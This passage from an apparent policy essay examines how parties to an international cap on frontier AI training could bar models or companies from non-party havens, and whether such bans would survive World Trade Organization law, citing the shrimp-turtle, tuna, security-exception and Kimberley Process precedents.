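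By these estimates, a company-wide ban would easily deter the hypothetical developer even if China stayed out, whereas a ban on the model alone might not deter it even if China joined. The parties should therefore bar the company, but that would give it a reason to put the haven project in a separate firm with different owners on paper. The parties would again need to find out who controls shell companies, and the EU's rule about corporate groups would help only if they could prove that the firms belonged to the same group.

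The estimate also assumes the developer wants money from ordinary customers. Lost sales would not deter a state that expected a military advantage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* calls it uncertain whether countries with and without advanced AI would keep gaining from trade with each other. If one haven's AI became far more capable than everyone else's, access to foreign markets might matter much less to that haven.

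### World trade law

A country outside the agreement could challenge a ban on models trained there at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit discrimination between trading partners. The parties cannot remove a non-party's WTO rights by signing a treaty among themselves. Countries could also dispute which WTO rules apply, because a server with a model installed is a good, while access to a model over the internet is more likely a service. Countries have promised open markets only for the services they listed in their WTO commitments.

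Trager and colleagues think that import bans based on certification would probably be lawful. The WTO agreements on goods and services both let governments restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, if the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily. To decide what is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as important enough. The other factors depend on how the ban is designed, and a ban that let distilled models through would be harder to defend as effective.

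Governments once had good reason to doubt that they could restrict a product because of how it was made. In the early 1990s two trade panels rejected American bans on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, though the rulings never took formal effect. But in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body considered an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. It held that protecting turtles could justify such a ban, but ruled against the way the United States applied it.

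One of the WTO Appellate Body's objections to the American shrimp ban was that it kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets just because the boats fished in the waters of an uncertified country. The United States then made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate with the countries affected, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised ban. A market rule for AI would be safer legally if developers in uncertified countries could still sell a model by proving that they had kept to the cap. This would put less pressure on their governments to join the agreement, but developers would still have a reason to stay under the cap.

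Starting with a small group of countries creates another legal weakness. The WTO agreement on technical barriers gives some protection to rules based on international standards, and Trager and colleagues hope the IAIO could supply those standards. In a later tuna case, decided in 2012, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the organization that set it only by invitation. For its standards to qualify, an IAIO run by a few powerful states would need to let any WTO member join on equal terms.

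Governments might prefer to rely on the security exception, which lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The goods agreement limits this exception to certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". A WTO panel decided in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. Another panel rejected American steel tariffs in 2022 because it found no such emergency. The parties to a cap would have to show that a forbidden training run, or the threat of one, amounted to an emergency. A UN Security Council resolution would settle the matter, since the exception also covers duties under the UN Charter, but any permanent member could veto it.

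The parties could also ask the WTO for a waiver in advance. In 2003 its members waived their rules for countries that banned trade in rough diamonds with states outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, so the parties would have to persuade many countries that had not joined the cap. If they barred the models without a waiver and lost a case, they could appeal. The ruling would not bind them while the appeal was pending, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.
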